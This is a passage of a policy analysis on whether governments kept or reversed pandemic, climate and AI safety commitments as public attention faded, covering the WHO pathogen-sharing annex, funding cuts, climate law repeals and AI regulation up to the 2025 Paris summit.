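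On 20 May 2025 the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of the WHO's members, adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a legally binding treaty. The WHO had declared the COVID-19 emergency over two years earlier, which suggests that governments don't always lose interest once an alarm passes.

Negotiators postponed the hardest part of the agreement, an annex on sharing pathogens and the products made from them. No country can sign the agreement until the assembly adopts the annex. It was due in May 2026, and negotiators now aim for May 2027.

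#### What the annex trades

The two sides of the bargain have something to offer at different times. When a new virus appears, the country where it emerges has the samples and genetic sequences that laboratories elsewhere need to develop tests and vaccines. Months later, drug companies, most of them in richer countries, have those products. A country that hands over its samples in the first week has nothing left to bargain with when the vaccines arrive. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending H5N1 bird flu samples to the WHO for this reason, after a foreign company used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not have been able to afford.

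The agreement tries to solve this by fixing the terms in advance. Countries would share samples and sequences quickly through WHO-coordinated laboratories. In return, participating manufacturers would sign binding contracts to give the WHO rapid access to about 20% of their production of relevant vaccines, treatments and tests in a pandemic emergency. *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal*, from Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the treaty, accurately reports that manufacturers would donate at least 10% of production and sell the rest of the 20% at affordable prices. A company making 100 million doses a month would therefore aim to set aside 20 million, at least 10 million of them free.

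The disputes are about when each side's duties begin. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, gives the most detailed account, though he writes for a campaigning organisation and relies heavily on delegates from developing countries. Many countries, especially richer ones, want a government to notify the WHO within 24 hours of identifying a dangerous pathogen. The European Union worries that a country could otherwise withhold a discovery because it saw no active risk. Many other countries want to assess the risk first, since a new virus found in a remote animal population may pose no immediate danger to people.

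The timing of the benefits is harder to settle. Some developed countries want access to pathogens that might cause a serious epidemic but not a pandemic, without promising products in return at that stage. Delegates from developing countries say they cannot accept a duty to share pathogens unless benefits also begin early. Countries also disagree about how to define a pathogen with pandemic potential. Most developed countries want the definition to "include" the pathogens on an agreed list, which leaves room for others, while many developing countries want it to be "comprised of" specified categories, so that they know how far their duties extend.

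Governments can fail to agree on such terms while paying close attention. Negotiators held nine rounds of talks between July 2025 and November 2026, which governments would probably have let lapse if they had lost interest. The ninth round produced "significant progress" but no final text, and negotiators scheduled three more for January to March 2027, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies*. The agreement itself was a year late, partly because of the same dispute.

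Low political attention may still make a deal harder. A health minister whose voters rarely think about pandemics has little reason to overrule the drug industry, or to give up control of samples, to finish on time. Cullinan (2026), in *As Global Pandemic Approach Flounders, Experts Offer Blueprint To Protect All Citizens*, thought other crises had made leaders less interested in preparedness. That is a journalist's impression, but it would help explain why neither side has made the concession needed for a deal.

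### The withdrawal from the WHO and the UN vote

Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO on his first day back in office, and the withdrawal took effect on 22 January 2026, after the required year's notice. The organisation lost its largest funder, and Argentina gave notice soon afterward. Both governments cited the WHO's handling of COVID-19 among their reasons, so the withdrawals were policy reversals based on a different lesson from the pandemic, rather than a result of fading attention to it.

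The American objections also shaped a United Nations meeting on pandemics in New York on 25 September 2026, the second after one in 2023. Leaders were due to approve a non-binding political declaration by consensus. The United Nations' *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure* (2026), a draft from July, merely looked forward to "a timely conclusion" of the talks on the annex. The United States and a few other countries still blocked consensus. American officials objected to references to the annex and to what they called "divisive ideologies that lack definitional consensus".

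The General Assembly adopted the declaration on 12 October by 153 votes to three, according to allAfrica's *General Assembly Adopts Pandemic Declaration, but Not By Consensus*. Argentina, Israel and the United States voted against it, and New Zealand and Paraguay abstained. Accounts differ on who had objected in September. Fakti.bg's *US and EU block declaration on future pandemics*, a Bulgarian report citing the Associated Press, adds the European Union to the objectors, saying it wanted more accountability for how the money was spent. If so, the EU objected to the terms, because no EU country voted against the declaration or abstained.

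The vote suggests that only a few governments oppose international preparedness as such. It is weaker evidence that the others are committed to it, because the declaration is non-binding. The declaration acknowledges an annual funding gap of $15 billion, the same figure the G20 panel gave in 2021. A coalition of advocates quoted in allAfrica's *Now Countries Must Make Good On Their Words* says it contains few measurable or dated commitments. Governments will review progress in about two years.

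### Britain and Germany

Britain has investigated its failures thoroughly. The first report of its COVID-19 Inquiry, in July 2024, found that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic, influenza, using a strategy from 2011. Its ten recommendations included a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, and the government ran a large one, Exercise Pegasus, in autumn 2025. This partly meets Birkland's standard for learning, because people debated what had gone wrong and officials acted on the result. But the inquiry also found that officials had not acted on many of the lessons from a 2016 exercise, which had exposed serious weaknesses. The value of Pegasus will therefore depend mostly on what officials do with its results.

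British budgets are harder to interpret. The UK Health Security Agency, founded in 2021, lost billions of pounds when mass testing ended, but that money had paid for the COVID-19 response, not for preparedness. Foreign aid is a better guide to priorities. A Conservative government cut it from 0.7% to 0.5% of national income in 2021, while COVID-19 was still killing many people in Britain, and blamed the pandemic's damage to the public finances. In February 2025 a Labour government announced a further cut, to 0.3% by 2027, to pay for defence. Fading attention to the pandemic can't explain the first cut, which came too early, and since both parties cut aid, a change of government doesn't explain the pattern either.

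Britain's support for CEPI has fallen as well. The government pledged £160 million in 2022, according to *UK pledges £160 million to boost global vaccine development*, and up to £100 million in September 2026. Both pledges were for five-year plans, and the second was at least 37.5% smaller before inflation. In the same week as the 2026 pledge, Britain told the UN that it was spending £78 million on the Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, according to *UK Pledges Up to £100 Million to CEPI* (2026). That is more than three-quarters of the most it has promised CEPI for five years of work on future outbreaks.

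Germany's cuts affect preparedness more directly. Its draft budget for 2027 would increase total spending by 5.9%, to €555.4 billion, mainly for defence. Sassmannshausen (2026) reports in *Germany Plans More Cuts To Global Health Funding* that the health ministry's flexible fund for international health would fall by 15.3%, to €47.33 million. This fund supports pandemic prevention, but also work on drug-resistant infections and HIV. The WHO's Pandemic Hub in Berlin, which looks for early signs of outbreaks, would get €15 million again after losing half its German funding the year before. Parliament can still change the draft.

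Cutting the flexible fund saves about €8.5 million, or one euro in every 65,000 of the federal budget. Germany could easily afford to keep funding it, so the cut reflects priorities more than need. The ministry said that pandemic prevention remained a key priority, and there was no campaign against the fund, no dispute over a costly rule and no announcement that the risk had fallen. A large Ebola epidemic was also under way. By mid-September it had caused more than 7,200 confirmed cases and over 3,500 deaths, according to CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026).

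Of the cases outside the United States, the German one comes closest to the test for fading attention, in which funding runs out even though nobody opposes it. The fit is imperfect because Germany got a new chancellor in May 2025, although the Social Democrats governed both before and after and hold the finance ministry. Competition from defence, of the kind Hilgartner and Bosk described, may also explain the cut better than the passage of time since COVID-19.

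Some advocates have responded by trying to link preparedness to defence, which is attracting money. At a conference in Berlin in October 2026, health officials and drug company executives urged governments to treat preparedness as "biodefence", a matter of national security (Sassmannshausen, 2026, *Treat Pandemic Preparedness As Strategic ‘Biodefence’, Industry And Health Leaders Urge*). The G20 panel had already suggested that wealthy countries spend 0.5% to 1% of their defence and security budgets on such work.

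### Whether some of the cuts were a correction

These shortfalls are a problem only if the original requests were reasonable. Von Agris and colleagues, of the REPPARE research group at Leeds, argue that the requests were not. The Brownstone Institute, an American organisation that opposed lockdowns, supported their work. The funding is a reason to check their claims, but several of their criticisms are good.

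They first dispute the claim that outbreaks are becoming more common. One study the panel relied on counted 72 outbreaks of animal origin between 1963 and 2019, excluding influenza and some other diseases, and found a rising trend. The rise could be due to genetic tests developed over the same decades, which can identify viruses that scientists previously couldn't tell apart. The 72 outbreaks also killed only 17,232 people, and Ebola and the related Marburg virus caused more than 90% of those deaths.

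To show that the money could do more good elsewhere, they compare pandemics with diseases that kill people every year. They calculate that epidemics and pandemics killed about 19,000 people a year in the half-century before COVID-19, adjusted to today's population, compared with more than 600,000 a year for malaria and 1.2 million for tuberculosis.

The average depends heavily on the period chosen. It excludes COVID-19, and it is too low to include the influenza pandemic of 1968–1969, which the group itself says killed just over a million people. Adding only COVID-19, and extending the period to 2023, raises the average to roughly 160,000 a year if we use the 7.5 million deaths reported to the WHO. The average rises to nearly 400,000 if we use the estimate of more than 20 million excess deaths that the WHO's director-general gave at the UN meeting, reported in Gulf News' *World leaders renew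 commitment to pandemic preparedness*. Both figures are still below malaria's toll, so the comparison keeps some force. But an average over decades with few deaths is a poor guide to the danger when rare events cause most of the deaths.

The group's third criticism concerns an estimate, cited by the panel, that pandemics will cost the world over $700 billion a year on average. The estimate is based on epidemics from 1600 to 1945, before most modern medicine, and values every life equally, although COVID-19 mainly killed old people. It also treats the economic losses of 2020 as typical, although governments caused many of them by closing businesses and schools. The group concedes that it is difficult to separate the effect of the virus from the effect of lockdowns, and that countries with few restrictions suffered too. But if preparedness makes lockdowns less likely, the losses it avoids belong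 in the calculation.

The panel's case rests on more than history. In its 2025 report, it argued that travel, contact with animals and humanitarian crises are increasing the risk, and that new technology makes accidental or deliberate releases more likely. Past deaths are little help in estimating the risk of such releases. The spending could also be worthwhile even if the estimate of losses is much too high. An extra $34 billion would pay for itself by preventing about 5% of losses if pandemics cost $712 billion a year, or almost half if they cost a tenth as much. The disagreement is therefore largely about how well preparedness works, and neither side has strong evidence on that.

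Even if REPPARE is right, its argument does not explain why governments cut funding. None of those described here justified its cuts by saying that pandemics were less likely or less costly than it had thought. Britain and Germany moved money towards defence, and aid for malaria and tuberculosis also came under pressure. A cut made for other reasons could still be a sensible correction, but it is not evidence that a government had revised its judgement of pandemic risk.

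### What remains

Much of what governments created after 2020 still exists.

| Created since 2020 | Condition in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| WHO Pandemic Hub, Berlin | Operating with half its earlier German funding; new five-year strategy to detect threats within 24 hours |
| Pandemic Fund | Making grants, including a new round for high-risk countries that had received none |
| Centres for sharing pathogens and making vaccines in more regions | Expanded since 2023, according to governments at the UN meeting |
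| Amended health regulations | In force, without the United States |
| Pandemic Agreement | Adopted, but not open for signature |

Some of the money has produced skills that should last beyond a single grant. The Pandemic Fund's *Strengthening Global Health Security* (2026) reports that its projects have trained more than 140,000 health workers to recognise early signs of an outbreak and more than 2,400 specialists to investigate them. 71% of projects also report better detection and analysis of disease, though the people running them have an interest in showing progress.

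The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board concluded in May 2026 that the world was not safer from pandemics. It found that new initiatives had improved parts of preparedness, but that political division, environmental damage and global travel were offsetting the gains. The board is an advocate and has reason to stress what is missing, but its comparison of vaccine delivery times is hard to dismiss. Mpox vaccines took almost two years to reach the poor countries affected, compared with 17 months for COVID-19 vaccines, even though a working mpox vaccine already existed and companies had to invent the COVID-19 vaccines first.

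The board's mandate ends in 2026, and the secretariat that tracks the 100 Days Mission is due to close in 2027. The board has asked governments to create a permanent, independent monitor of pandemic risk. Without one, it will be harder to tell whether the laboratories and trained staff are still there when the next pandemic begins.

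## Climate laws made and unmade

Political attention to climate change has risen and fallen twice since 2006. Each time, governments passed major laws and later repealed or weakened some of them. The first round ended before Donald Trump entered politics, so it offers some evidence about reversals he did not cause.

### The first round, 2006 to 2014

In October 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern told the British government that unchecked warming could cost the equivalent of at least 5% of world output every year, compared with about 1% for preventing the worst of it. Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* came out the same year. Britain passed its Climate Change Act in November 2008, with a handful of MPs voting against it. The European Union agreed on targets for 2020 a month later.

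In June 2009 the US House of Representatives voted 219 to 212 for a cap-and-trade bill, which would have limited total emissions and issued permits that companies could trade. Senate Democratic leaders gave up on the bill in July 2010, without a vote, because they couldn't find the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster.

Fading attention probably contributed to the bill's failure. Unemployment had reached 10% by October 2009, and concern about climate change fell during the recession. But the bill had met strong opposition while attention was still high. Opponents called it "cap and tax", and 44 House Democrats voted against it, many of them from districts that depended on coal or heavy industry. A change of government can't explain the failure, because Democrats held the presidency and both chambers of Congress throughout.

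The Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which began in April 2010, did not save the climate bill. The bill's Senate sponsors had been offering more offshore drilling in exchange for support from Republicans and oil-state Democrats, and the spill made that offer much harder for other Democrats to accept.

Australia's carbon price took effect in July 2012 at A$23 a tonne. Its visible cost gave the opposition a good campaign issue. Tony Abbott, the opposition leader, promised to "axe the tax" and won the election of September 2013, and his government repealed the carbon price in July 2014. The price had been one of the main issues in Australian politics for years, so attention had not faded.

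Abbott also tried to abolish the Clean Energy Finance Corporation, a public lender created alongside the carbon price, but the Senate refused. The lender helped businesses pay for projects, whereas households saw the carbon price in their electricity bills.

### Laws passed after the protests

In August 2018 the Swedish teenager Greta Thunberg began a school strike that grew into marches by millions of people in September 2019. In June 2019 Britain adopted a legal target of net-zero emissions by 2050. That December the European Commission announced the European Green Deal, a plan to reach the same goal across the EU.

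COVID-19 then took attention away from climate change, but lawmaking continued. In June 2021, the EU adopted a binding target to cut emissions by 55% from 1990 levels by 2030. The US Inflation Reduction Act followed in August 2022, when most American voters were more concerned about rising prices than about climate change. It passed because Joe Manchin, who had blocked the previous bill, agreed to a smaller one while Democrats still controlled Congress.

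The largest climate law in American history passed almost three years after the biggest protests. No Republican voted for it, so it had powerful opponents from the start.

### Leaving the climate treaties

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries set their own emissions targets and report on them. On 20 January 2025 Trump ordered the United States to leave. In the order, *Putting America First in International Environmental Agreements* (White House, 2025), he argued that such agreements did not reflect American values and sent taxpayers' money to countries that did not need or deserve it. He treated American obligations as ending at once, but withdrawal takes a year. It took effect on 27 January 2026, according to the United Nations' official notice, *United States of America* (2025).

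By then Trump had gone further, signing the White House's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) on 7 January 2026. Its list of 66 organisations included the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the UN climate convention, as the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations* (2026) confirms. The convention is the 1992 treaty that underlies the Paris Agreement and the annual climate conferences. No other country has announced that it wants to leave, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*.

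In the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026), the White House accused many of the 66 bodies of promoting "radical climate policies" that conflicted with American sovereignty and economic strength. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the institutions wasteful and poorly run. The second UN notice, *United States of America* (2026), sets the departure for 27 February 2027, so in late 2026 the United States is outside the Paris Agreement but still a party to the convention.

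Leaving the convention could be harder to undo than leaving the Paris Agreement, which Biden rejoined by sending a letter on his first day in office in 2021. AP's *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026) explains that he and Obama could join the agreement without asking the Senate because it had unanimously approved the convention in 1992. A future president would have to rejoin the convention before rejoining the agreement, and lawyers disagree about whether the 1992 approval would still count.

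Both withdrawals were deliberate and are best explained by the change of government. American membership of the Paris Agreement has changed with each of the last three changes of president. Other governments haven't followed. According to the Brussels Times' *US leaves Paris climate agreement again, despite being world's 2nd largest emitter* (2026), even Argentina, which followed Trump out of the WHO, stayed in the agreement.

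#### COP31

The other countries still struggled to agree. Their 2026 conference, COP31, ended in Antalya, Türkiye, on 22 November without the overall political agreement its hosts had sought. The last UN climate talks to end without a deal were in Copenhagen in 2009, according to *Klimatická konference COP31 ztroskotala. Shodu ve třech oblastech ale přece jen přinesla* on the Czech site Centrum.cz.

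The main dispute was over fossil fuels. Countries had agreed in Dubai in 2023 to move away from them, but the last draft in Antalya did not mention them and kept its references to carbon capture. Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports that the European Union, Panama and the Marshall Islands were among those that objected. Sources close to the Turkish presidency gave a different account in Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*, saying that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels but that the EU had then raised objections over trade.

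On either account, some governments refused a deal because they cared about its terms, not because they had lost interest. Countries also settled many smaller matters, including rules for carbon markets. The presidency counted 36 agreed agenda items, while Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B* counts 46 formal decisions, probably because some items produced more than one.

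Money for poorer countries to adapt to climate change looks more like a case of neglect. Governments had promised at the previous conference to triple it by 2035, but in Antalya they couldn't agree on the baseline. Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026) reports pledges of about $50 million to the Adaptation Fund, whose target for 2026–2029 is at least $1.2 billion. Like the Pandemic Fund, it depends on voluntary contributions from governments that are under pressure to spend elsewhere.

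### The endangerment finding

After the cap-and-trade bill failed, American climate policy relied heavily on an older law, the Clean Air Act. The Supreme Court had ruled in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants under the act and told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to decide whether they endanger people. In 2009 the agency found that they do. This "endangerment finding" required it to limit emissions from new vehicles and supported later rules for power plants.

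The endangerment finding survived Trump's first term, but the EPA repealed it in February 2026 in *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (EPA, 2026). The repeal took effect on 20 April and ended all federal greenhouse-gas standards for cars and trucks. It left the limits for power plants and other stationary sources in place, as Foley & Lardner's *Trump Administration Repeals Endangerment Finding* points out, but made them easier to challenge.

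The EPA gave two main reasons. It argued that Congress had written this part of the Clean Air Act for pollution that harms people locally or regionally, and that an agency needs clearer permission to regulate something as large as climate change. It also argued that vehicle standards were futile because, by its own modelling, eliminating emissions from every vehicle in the country would change global temperature and sea level by less than the margin of error in measuring them.

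The agency had proposed a third reason, that the science behind the finding was unreliable, but left it out of the final rule. EPA head Lee Zeldin still had doubts about the science, but the agency wrote that it was not relying on a new judgement of the danger. The repeal therefore does not show that the EPA had found the risk to be lower than before.

The futility argument is a weak guide to climate policy. The EPA estimated in 2009 that American vehicles produced 4.3% of the world's greenhouse-gas emissions, more than most countries emit from all sources. If that is too little to matter, almost every government could make the same excuse. The legal argument about what Congress intended is stronger, especially because the Supreme Court has narrowed the powers of agencies since 2007.

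The EPA also argued for the repeal on cost grounds, claiming it would save more than $1.3 trillion, according to GRC Report's *EPA Reverses 2009 Endangerment Finding in Major Shift for U.S. Climate Regulation*. In The Independent's *Public health, green groups sue EPA over repeal of rule*, Zeldin blames the finding for regulations that "strangled entire sectors" of the economy.

However, the industries that stood to save money did not all want the finding repealed. Nilsen (2026) reports in *19 years ago, the Supreme Court told EPA it could regulate climate* that the American Petroleum Institute and other major industry groups had not fought for repeal. Without a federal system, they could face differing state laws and more lawsuits. Jody Freeman, a Harvard law professor who advised Obama on climate, thought industry would prefer a weak regulator to none. The new administration and its political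 allies therefore explain the repeal better than pressure from oil companies does.

Seventeen health and environmental groups sued over the repeal on 18 February 2026, and a coalition led by four states followed on 19 March, according to Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026). Watts Up With That?, a blog hostile to climate regulation, complained in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026) that by mid-August the federal appeals court in Washington had still not set a timetable for the main arguments. On 5 October the court refused a request from young plaintiffs to suspend the repeal during the case (Lotshaw, 2026, *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Nix Of GHG Endangerment Finding*), so the repeal remains in force.

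The outcome could last much longer than one presidency. None of the five justices in the 2007 majority is still on the Supreme Court, but three of the four dissenters are. If the court accepts the EPA's reading of the law, a later administration could not restore the finding unless Congress passed a new law.

### Whether beneficiaries protected the Inflation Reduction Act

The Inflation Reduction Act is a good test of Patashnik's theory that reforms last when businesses have invested in them. The act created or expanded 20 tax credits for clean energy and efficiency, according to the Congressional Research Service. Its supporters hoped that companies would build factories in Republican areas, whose representatives would then defend the credits.

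The first part of that plan worked. By most counts, about three-quarters of the announced investment in clean-energy factories went to districts with Republican representatives, many of them in the South, where land and labour were cheap. In August 2024, 18 House Republicans asked their leaders not to repeal all the credits, and 21 signed a similar letter in March 2025. Republicans could lose only three votes on a party-line bill, so these members had more than enough votes to block one.

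On 3 July 2025 the House voted 218 to 214 for Trump's main tax bill, which ended or restricted most of the credits. Only two Republicans voted against it, so nearly everyone who had signed the 2025 letter supported it. Trump signed the bill the next day.

| Credit | After the 2025 law |
|---|---|
| New, used and commercial electric vehicles | Ended on 30 September 2025 |
| Home efficiency and rooftop solar bought by homeowners | Ended on 31 December 2025 |
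| Wind and solar power | Only for projects that began construction by 4 July 2026 or enter service by the end of 2027 |
| Parts made in American factories | Wind parts lose the credit after 2027; battery and solar parts keep it into the early 2030s |
| Nuclear, geothermal and battery storage | Mostly kept, with limits on foreign suppliers |
| Carbon capture | Kept |
| Low-carbon fuels, including some ethanol | Extended to the end of 2029 |

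The end dates for vehicles, wind and solar come from EY (2025), an accountancy firm. National Law Review notes that the law also kept credits for nuclear energy and "clean coal".

Patashnik's theory does not explain the overall result well, because Congress quickly cut back a policy that had attracted heavy private investment. It better explains which parts of the policy survived. Oil companies supported carbon capture and farmers supported low-carbon fuels, and both groups had long-standing ties to the Republican Party. Buyers of electric cars had no similar group supporting them.

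Wind power is the main exception, since it lost its credit despite having large Republican constituencies in Iowa and Texas. The House's first version would have given wind and solar developers 60 days to start construction, but Republican senators including Iowa's Chuck Grassley helped extend that to a year. Trump, who has long opposed wind farms, responded on 7 July by ordering the Treasury to enforce the deadlines strictly. He called wind and solar expensive, unreliable and dependent on foreign suppliers.

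The manufacturing credit shows how beneficiaries can protect their own money without protecting the rest of the policy. A battery factory in Georgia can still claim the credit for each battery it makes, but it loses some customers because the law ended the credit that helped people buy the cars those batteries go into.

This does not decisively refute the theory, for two reasons. First, less than three years had passed since the act became law, so many factories were unfinished and some companies could still cancel their plans. Second, members were voting on more than the credits, so a Republican who valued a factory might still have judged the whole bill worth supporting. Without it, most of Trump's 2017 income tax cuts would have expired at the end of 2025, raising taxes for most households. Cutting the credits also saved roughly half a trillion dollars over ten years, which helped pay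 for the bill.

Faded attention had little to do with the cuts. Republicans had opposed the act since 2022, and they made the cuts through budget reconciliation, the process Democrats had used to pass it, so they needed no Democratic votes. The change of government made this possible, and the need for savings was a further reason to do it. Visible costs mattered less than in Australia because tax credits add to the deficit and don't appear on electricity bills.

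### Europe, Canada and Britain

The European Union weakened several climate rules without a comparable change of government. Ursula von der Leyen led the European Commission throughout, although the June 2024 elections moved the European Parliament to the right.

The EU's largest retreat was on company reporting. In April 2025 it delayed most of the new duties to report on climate and other environmental and social matters by two years. In December negotiators agreed to limit these duties to companies with more than 1,000 employees and a turnover above €450 million, which exempted more than four-fifths of the companies originally covered. They also dropped a requirement that the largest companies adopt plans to cut their emissions. The stated aim was to reduce paperwork and make European business more competitive.

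The EU then let carmakers meet their 2025 emissions target on average over three years, which spared some of them large fines. A law passed in 2023 required new cars to emit no carbon dioxide from 2035. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a 90% cut instead, with carmakers offsetting the rest through low-carbon steel and fuels. The proposal needed approval from the Parliament and national governments.

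In both cases, the retreat came as companies began to face the costs. The first large companies published their reports in 2025, when the tighter car target also took effect. Business lobbying and competition from China and the United States therefore explain the timing better than fading attention does. Gravey and Jordan found very little dismantling of this kind up to 2016, so these changes were a break with the past.

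In December 2025 the EU agreed to its first binding target for 2040, a 90% cut in emissions from 1990 levels. Countries can cover up to five percentage points of that with credits for reductions elsewhere in the world, which makes the target weaker than a 90% domestic cut. The same deal delayed carbon pricing for heating and road fuels from 2027 to 2028.

Canada's consumer carbon charge is the clearest case of a visible cost. It added about 17.6 Canadian cents to a litre of petrol in early 2025. The government returned most of the revenue in rebates, and most households received more than they paid directly. But drivers saw the price every time they filled up, while the rebate came only four times a year. The Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, campaigned for years on the slogan "axe the tax", which Abbott had also used.

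On 14 March 2025, his first day as Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney ordered the carbon charge cut to zero from 1 April, saying it had become too divisive. He was about to face an election in which the charge was a major issue. Neither lost interest nor a change of ruling party explains his decision, because he had long supported carbon pricing and his Liberal Party had introduced the charge. Canada kept a separate carbon price, which few voters see, for large industrial emitters.

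In Britain, the Conservative leader Kemi Badenoch pledged in October 2025 to repeal the Climate Change Act if her party won power. She argued that its targets made energy more expensive and harmed the economy. The pledge ended a consensus that had lasted since 2008. The former Conservative prime minister Theresa May, whose government had adopted the net-zero target, called the pledge a "catastrophic mistake".

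### What persisted

The Climate Change Act requires the government to set legal limits on emissions for five-year periods, with advice from an independent committee. It survived the recession, Brexit and fourteen years of Conservative-led government, including long periods when few people talked about climate change. It came under threat when a major party took a strong interest in repealing it. This fits Baumgartner and Jones's point that low attention can protect a policy.

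Europe's emissions trading system, which began in 2005, is older and has survived worse trouble. It makes power stations, factories and airlines hand over a permit for each tonne they emit. The recession left companies with far too many permits, and in 2013 the price fell below €3 a tonne, too low to change much. That April the European Parliament rejected a plan to raise the price by delaying the sale of new permits, but it approved a revised version in July.

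The EU then made more substantial repairs, creating a reserve in 2015 to absorb surplus permits. In late 2017 negotiators agreed to strengthen the reserve. Both decisions came before the protests of 2018–19. By 2024 emissions from the power stations and industry covered by the system were about half their 2005 level, though cheaper renewable energy and other policies also contributed.

Officials and specialists had therefore improved a failing policy between two peaks of public attention. The system also has advantages that Australia's carbon price lacked. Governments earn money by selling permits, and companies that hold spare permits would lose money if the system closed. A single election can't remove it, because the Commission must propose repeal and both the Parliament and a large majority of governments must agree.

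Worldwide investment in clean energy has also kept growing. The International Energy Agency expected it to reach about $2.2 trillion in 2025, twice the investment in fossil fuels. That total includes nuclear power, electricity grids and efficiency as well as wind and solar. China accounts for the largest share.

Much of this investment no longer depends on concern about the climate. Solar panels became about 90% cheaper during the 2010s, partly because Germany and other early buyers had subsidised them when they were still expensive. A later government can repeal such a subsidy without making the panels expensive again. This level of investment is still too low to meet the Paris goals. Climate Action Tracker, a research group cited by The Brussels Times, estimates that current policies would lead to 2.6°C of warming by the end of the century.

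## AI policy from the 2023 summit to early 2026

Clean energy had a large industry and years of falling costs behind it when governments turned against parts of climate policy, but AI safety policy had neither. Governments agreed on most of it in about six weeks at the end of 2023, while three of them were already resisting one of the main measures.

### What governments agreed in 2023

At the Bletchley Park summit on 1 and 2 November 2023, 28 countries, including China, and the European Union signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), which warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. The signatories resolved to cooperate on research and encouraged developers to be open about how they look for dangerous capabilities, but the declaration imposed no duties. Its first sentence also praises AI's "enormous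 global opportunities", so enthusiasm for the technology predated 2025. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, joined leading AI companies in backing cooperation on testing (UK government, *Safety Testing*, 2023).

The G7 had published its *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* two days earlier. In it, governments asked developers to check whether their models could copy themselves, or help people make weapons of mass destruction or break into computer systems. They called the code voluntary guidance for companies to follow while governments worked on more lasting rules.

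President Biden signed his executive order on the day the code appeared. Unlike the code, the order bound companies, because it relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents power over private industry for national defence. The order required the Commerce Department to demand reports from any company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences (Federal Register, 2023). Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and how it had performed in safety tests, including tests of whether it could help someone obtain a biological weapon.

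Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them, starting at a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about eleven and a half days. Real training runs use perhaps a third to a half of the maximum speed, so reaching the threshold would take roughly a month. The threshold was high for its time, and probably no model released while the order was in force crossed it. A company whose model did badly in tests had to tell the government, but the order still allowed the company to release it.

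The EU's rules go further. In December 2023 negotiators agreed to include general-purpose models in the AI Act, with extra duties for developers of the most capable ones. The law presumes that a model belongs to this group if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties were due to start in August 2025. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

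Britain and the United States also founded their AI safety institutes in November 2023. Neither institute could compel a company to hand over a model, so both relied on agreements with developers. Of the measures of 2023, only the American order and the EU's law bound any company.

### The retreat in dated steps

In November 2023, less than three weeks after the Bletchley summit, France, Germany and Italy objected to the EU's plans for general-purpose models. Reuters saw their joint paper and described it in *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (Inquirer, 2023). The three governments wanted developers to follow codes of conduct and publish descriptions of what their models could do, with no sanctions at first. They argued that the danger lies in how people use AI, not in the technology. That principle is reasonable for software that screens job applicants, but it works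 less well for a model that could help almost anyone design a pathogen, because only the developer can test the model before it spreads. The resistance weakened the rules somewhat, but the December agreement kept binding duties.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill would have required developers of the largest models to submit safety plans to the state's attorney general and to be able to switch off models they controlled. The attorney general could also have held developers liable for harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September (Newsom, 2024).

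Newsom accepted that there was a problem to solve and agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected to the bill's design. The bill covered models according to their size and cost, so it could miss a small but dangerous model while burdening a large one that did only harmless work. He also cited the federal AI safety institute, which was developing guidance on national security risks, as a sign that better-informed policy was coming, but a new federal administration took office less than four months later.

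Trump revoked Biden's AI order on the first day of his second term, in January 2025. Three days later he signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend or cancel whatever stood in the way of American "dominance" in AI. The reporting duties ended without Congress ever having voted on them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes, however, that an order Trump signed in June 2026 included tasks similar to some in Biden's.

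France called its February 2025 summit in Paris the AI Action Summit and used it to announce more than €109 billion of investment. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* counts 61 countries and regional blocs that signed the final declaration. The United States and Britain refused. The Americans disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and diversity. The British government said the text did not deal with the harder questions about national security, and the minister Baroness Twycross (2025) repeated this explanation to a member of the House of Lords five months later. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that he had trouble identifying what the government disagreed with (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*).

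French President Macron told the summit that he wanted less red tape but that AI still needed regulation, the German broadcaster DW reported.

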